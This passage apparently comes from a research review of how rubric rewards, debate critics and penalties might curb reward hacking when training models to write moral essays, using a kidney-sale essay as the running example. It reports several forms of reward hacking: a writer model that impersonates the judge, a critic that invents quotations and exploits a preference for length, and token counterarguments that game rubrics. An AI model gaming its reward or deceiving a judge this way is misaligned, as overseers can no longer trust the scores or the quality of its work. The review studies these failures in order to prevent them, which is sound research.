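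Dropout makes the reward for a shortcut less regular without changing what the rubric rewards on average. If the kidney rubric lost three of its six criteria at random at each step, there would be a 30% chance that "mentions objection A" survived while "replies to objection A" was dropped. Over many steps, a mention would earn the same share of the points as before. The researchers suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout, which would suit the reply criterion, but they did not test this.

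MetaRubric, the method that Fan and Yoon propose, rewrites the criteria as training goes on. It works in stages:

1. Each request gets a twin in which one relevant fact differs, with a rubric to match. A patient aged 40 might become a patient aged 60.
2. The judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three counts.
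3. After a round of training, criteria of a kind that the model often fails gain weight, within limits.
4. A model proposes clearer wording for an ambiguous criterion. The change goes through only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel and a second check finds that the meaning has stayed the same.

A loose criterion such as "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". In the kidney rubric, "replies to objection A" might become "gives a reason why people in debt would face less pressure to sell". A twin request could propose paying sellers at once instead of over ten years. An essay that gave the same stock reply to both requests would fail on one of them.

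Qwen3-4B reached 13.0 accuracy on the hard part of HealthBench after MetaRubric training, compared with 10.6 after ordinary rubric training. But another training algorithm reached 13.3 with a fixed rubric, and each result comes from a single run. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on the finished rubric, it scored only 9.0, which suggests that MetaRubric helped by adapting the rubric to the model's errors as they occurred, rather than by producing a better general-purpose rubric.

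Fan and Yoon used only medical tasks. For moral essays, the rule that preserves the rubric's meaning would also preserve its gaps, such as the missing reply to objection B in the kidney rubric.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such gaps before training begins. One model writes a response meant to earn full marks under the rubric despite a serious defect. A verifier checks that it earns them, and a separate quality judge confirms the defect. A repair model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad response loses points and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

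The resulting rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets covering subjects such as reasoning, coding and safety, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt. Models trained on the repaired rubrics ranked first in 13 of 15 comparisons on general chat tests. When the attacking model only described possible defects and didn't write a response, accuracy fell to 71.7%. Yang and colleagues suspect that repairs based on unconfirmed defects penalise valid answers.

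Yang and colleagues did not test ethical argument, but their method fits token counterarguments well. The short kidney rubric asks only for a position and two mentions of objections, so an attacker could submit the token essay, and the repaired rubric would require replies to both objections. This works only if the quality judge treats an unanswered objection as a serious defect. If it takes "some critics worry about poverty" as a sign of fairness, the attack fails and the rubric doesn't change. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can pass into the rubric.

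### An opponent for the essay

A developer can train a critic to find bad replies instead of trying to predict them all. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on a judge model's scores. One model learned to play two roles, a writer who solves a mathematics problem and a critic who argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, which did not change during training, read the solution and the criticism and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the writer, the writer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

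Without a critic, the writer learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. The critic raised peak accuracy only modestly, but its larger benefit was that accuracy then held steady for much longer.

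The critic found real gaps, such as skipped steps, but it also quibbled about the wording of the problems. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward for winning overrode that instruction. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning first and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solution. In early trials without a limit on the length of critiques, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long ones. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic did learn to exploit the judge.

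In a blog post that shares its title with the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the developer keeps only the writer's first answer after training. The critic can therefore exaggerate, as long as it pushes the writer to improve that first answer. This suits moral essays, because the writer would have to anticipate criticism in the essay the user reads. If the writer mentions pressure on poor sellers and moves on, the critic can use that pressure as its best argument.

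The debate reward never used the answer key, so a developer could run the same training on arguments about kidney sales. But the researchers used the key to discover that accuracy was falling while the reward rose. Without it, a developer would not know whether training had gone wrong, or when to stop. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge in place of the key, though a stronger judge may also give high scores to writing that only sounds good.

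The judge can work through a mathematics problem and check a disputed step, but it has no comparable check for an essay on kidney sales. If it votes on whether the conclusion is right, it may reward its own moral opinion. If it votes on whether the essay has answered the critic, the critic can always raise one more objection, which brings back Govier's staircase of replies. The developer could limit the critic to one objection and judge the essay only on its answer to that objection. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective areas a judge may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones.

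A writer might also learn to avoid making claims the critic can attack. "The answer may depend on one's values" is hard to refute, so debate could encourage performative balance unless the judge counts failing to take a position as a loss.

### Rewarding answers to later questions

Henselmans and colleagues tested models by questioning them about their moral arguments, and a developer could turn this procedure into a reward. The model would write its essay, a second model would ask about the objections that matter most, and the first would answer while able to see its essay. A judge would score the answers, and the score would count towards the essay's reward. If the essay said that fears about poverty were "overblown", the second model could ask what would stop a creditor from demanding the sale.

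The closest test of this change is a longer version of Kenton and colleagues' debate, in which the writer answered the critic and received the same reward for that reply as for its solution. With the weakened judge, the extra round kept verdicts more accurate and nearly matched the results of the stronger judge without it. With the normal judge, it gave no advantage. The replies were poor examples of argument, with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

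The main weakness of this reward for essays is that users usually read only the first text. A model could put a token counterargument in the essay and give a good answer only when the user asks about it. Training would reward the essay and the reply together, even though most users would never see the reply.

Part of MetaRubric avoids this by testing a reader instead of the writer. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answers multiple-choice questions using only the response, which earns points for each correct answer. Fan and Yoon kept only questions that this model could not answer without the response. After the writer was trained this way, the small model's accuracy was 3.2 to 5.7 percentage points higher than after ordinary rubric training. This result is partly circular because the training directly rewarded correct answers.

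In the kidney case, a question might be "According to the essay, what would stop creditors from taking the payment?" A reader of the token essay couldn't answer it. But an essay could pass by stating that creditors can't seize instalments, even if it never connected that fact to its conclusion. A better question would be "What finding would lead the author to oppose sales?", which a reader can answer only if the essay says what its conclusion depends on. Medical questions can come from reference answers, but questions about a moral essay would have to come from its own claims. Neither Fan and Yoon nor Kenton and colleagues tried their methods on moral argument.

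Rewarding later answers could also teach a model to back away from its claims when questioned. If the judge scores each answer by itself, the model can narrow its claim a little each time until it is easy to defend. The judge would have to compare the last answer with the original essay and penalise changes that the model doesn't admit.

### Penalties for empty hedges and dropped objections

An and Du ran the only direct test of penalties on moral questions, deducting reward for an unclear decision. Zhang and colleagues used a reward that subtracted points for a wider mix of faults.

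The usual penalty is a deduction from a total, which a model can win back elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a medical rubric that tripled the weight of critical criteria and deducted points for recommending needless tests, but it did no better than the ordinary sum (25.3 against 26.0 for appropriateness). A stricter penalty is the *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels a group's points whatever else the response contains. The researchers added a needless high-risk test to the untrained model's answers, which raised the reward by 0.3 points under separate scoring but lowered it by 5.8 under groups with failure clauses. After training, however, removing the clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

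The rubric item for objection A could include a failure clause that cancels its points if the essay dismisses the worry with a label or a word like "overblown". A general penalty for unanswered objections would be riskier because an essay could score higher by mentioning none, as it could under Zhang and colleagues' formula. The model might also raise only objections that it can defeat, or invent one. A judge who checks only that each objection has a reply would accept "Some say that every kidney sale is theft, but a seller consents". Either the rubric or a critic therefore has to supply the objection.

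A different danger of penalising hedges is that it can reward false certainty. Perhaps nobody knows how many unpaid donors would drop out if the law allowed payment. An essay that says so is more accurate than one that promises 1,000 extra kidneys a year, but a judge that deducts points for "may" and "depends" would score the second essay higher. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' model shows that verdicts can become firmer without moral judgement improving. A narrower rule would penalise only empty hedges, and the same rubric would need a matching penalty for claims that go beyond the evidence.

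### A rubric item for objection A

The item below combines grouping with a failure clause and requires the judge to quote the essay. It is an illustration and has not been used in a training run.

A rubric for an essay on whether to legalize kidney sales could award 7 points or 0 for how the essay handles pressure on poor sellers. The grader copies the words from the essay that meet each of three requirements and awards 0 if any is missing. First, the essay must explain that a legal price would give creditors or relatives a reason to press people in debt to sell, and say which of its own claims this threatens. Second, it must either give a reason why the pressure would be weaker or would matter less than the benefits, or accept the objection. Repeating that kidneys save lives or that adults may choose does not count as a reason. Third, it must say whether its conclusion stays, narrows or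 falls because of the reply, and its final recommendation must agree. The essay also gets 0 if it later relies on a claim it has given up.

The quotations are meant to stop the judge from crediting a reply it has only inferred, and a simple program can check that the quoted words appear in the essay. The token essay gets 0 because "overblown" is not a reason. The essay that proposes instalments, limits its conclusion to sales on those terms and explains the threat to choice gets 7. The table shows how a careful judge would apply the item to the failing forms described earlier.

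| Failing form | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Only mentions the objection | Caught | There is no reply to quote |
| Dismisses it as "paternalism" | Caught | A label gives no reason |
| Repeats that kidneys save lives | Caught | Part 2 excludes it |
| Answers a worry about poor patients | Caught | The reply doesn't concern pressure on sellers |
| Attacks a weak version, such as "organ theft" | Caught | Part 1 specifies the strong version |
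| Concedes the point and changes nothing | Caught | Part 3 and the last line exclude it |
| Lists both sides, or ends with "balance all interests" | Caught | No conclusion stays, narrows or falls |
| Names a condition that makes no real difference | Often missed | "Only under careful regulation" can look like a narrower conclusion |
| Gives a relevant but poor reason | Missed | "Counsellors would remove the pressure" has the right form |
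| Mentions objection B and drops it | Missed | The item covers only objection A |

A second item could cover objection B, but each item the developer adds makes the essay longer and prescribes more of its content. Zhu and Lazar's complaint about unfair criteria applies here, since a good essay might leave out creditors and defend sales against a stronger objection that the rubric's author had not thought of, yet get 0 for this item.

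A poor reason is harder to deal with. A model could learn to write "This threatens my claim about choice, but counsellors would remove the pressure, so my conclusion stands" and adapt the sentence to any topic. The judge could quote words for all three parts. To refuse the points, the judge would have to know or work out that counselling a seller does nothing about the creditor waiting at home.
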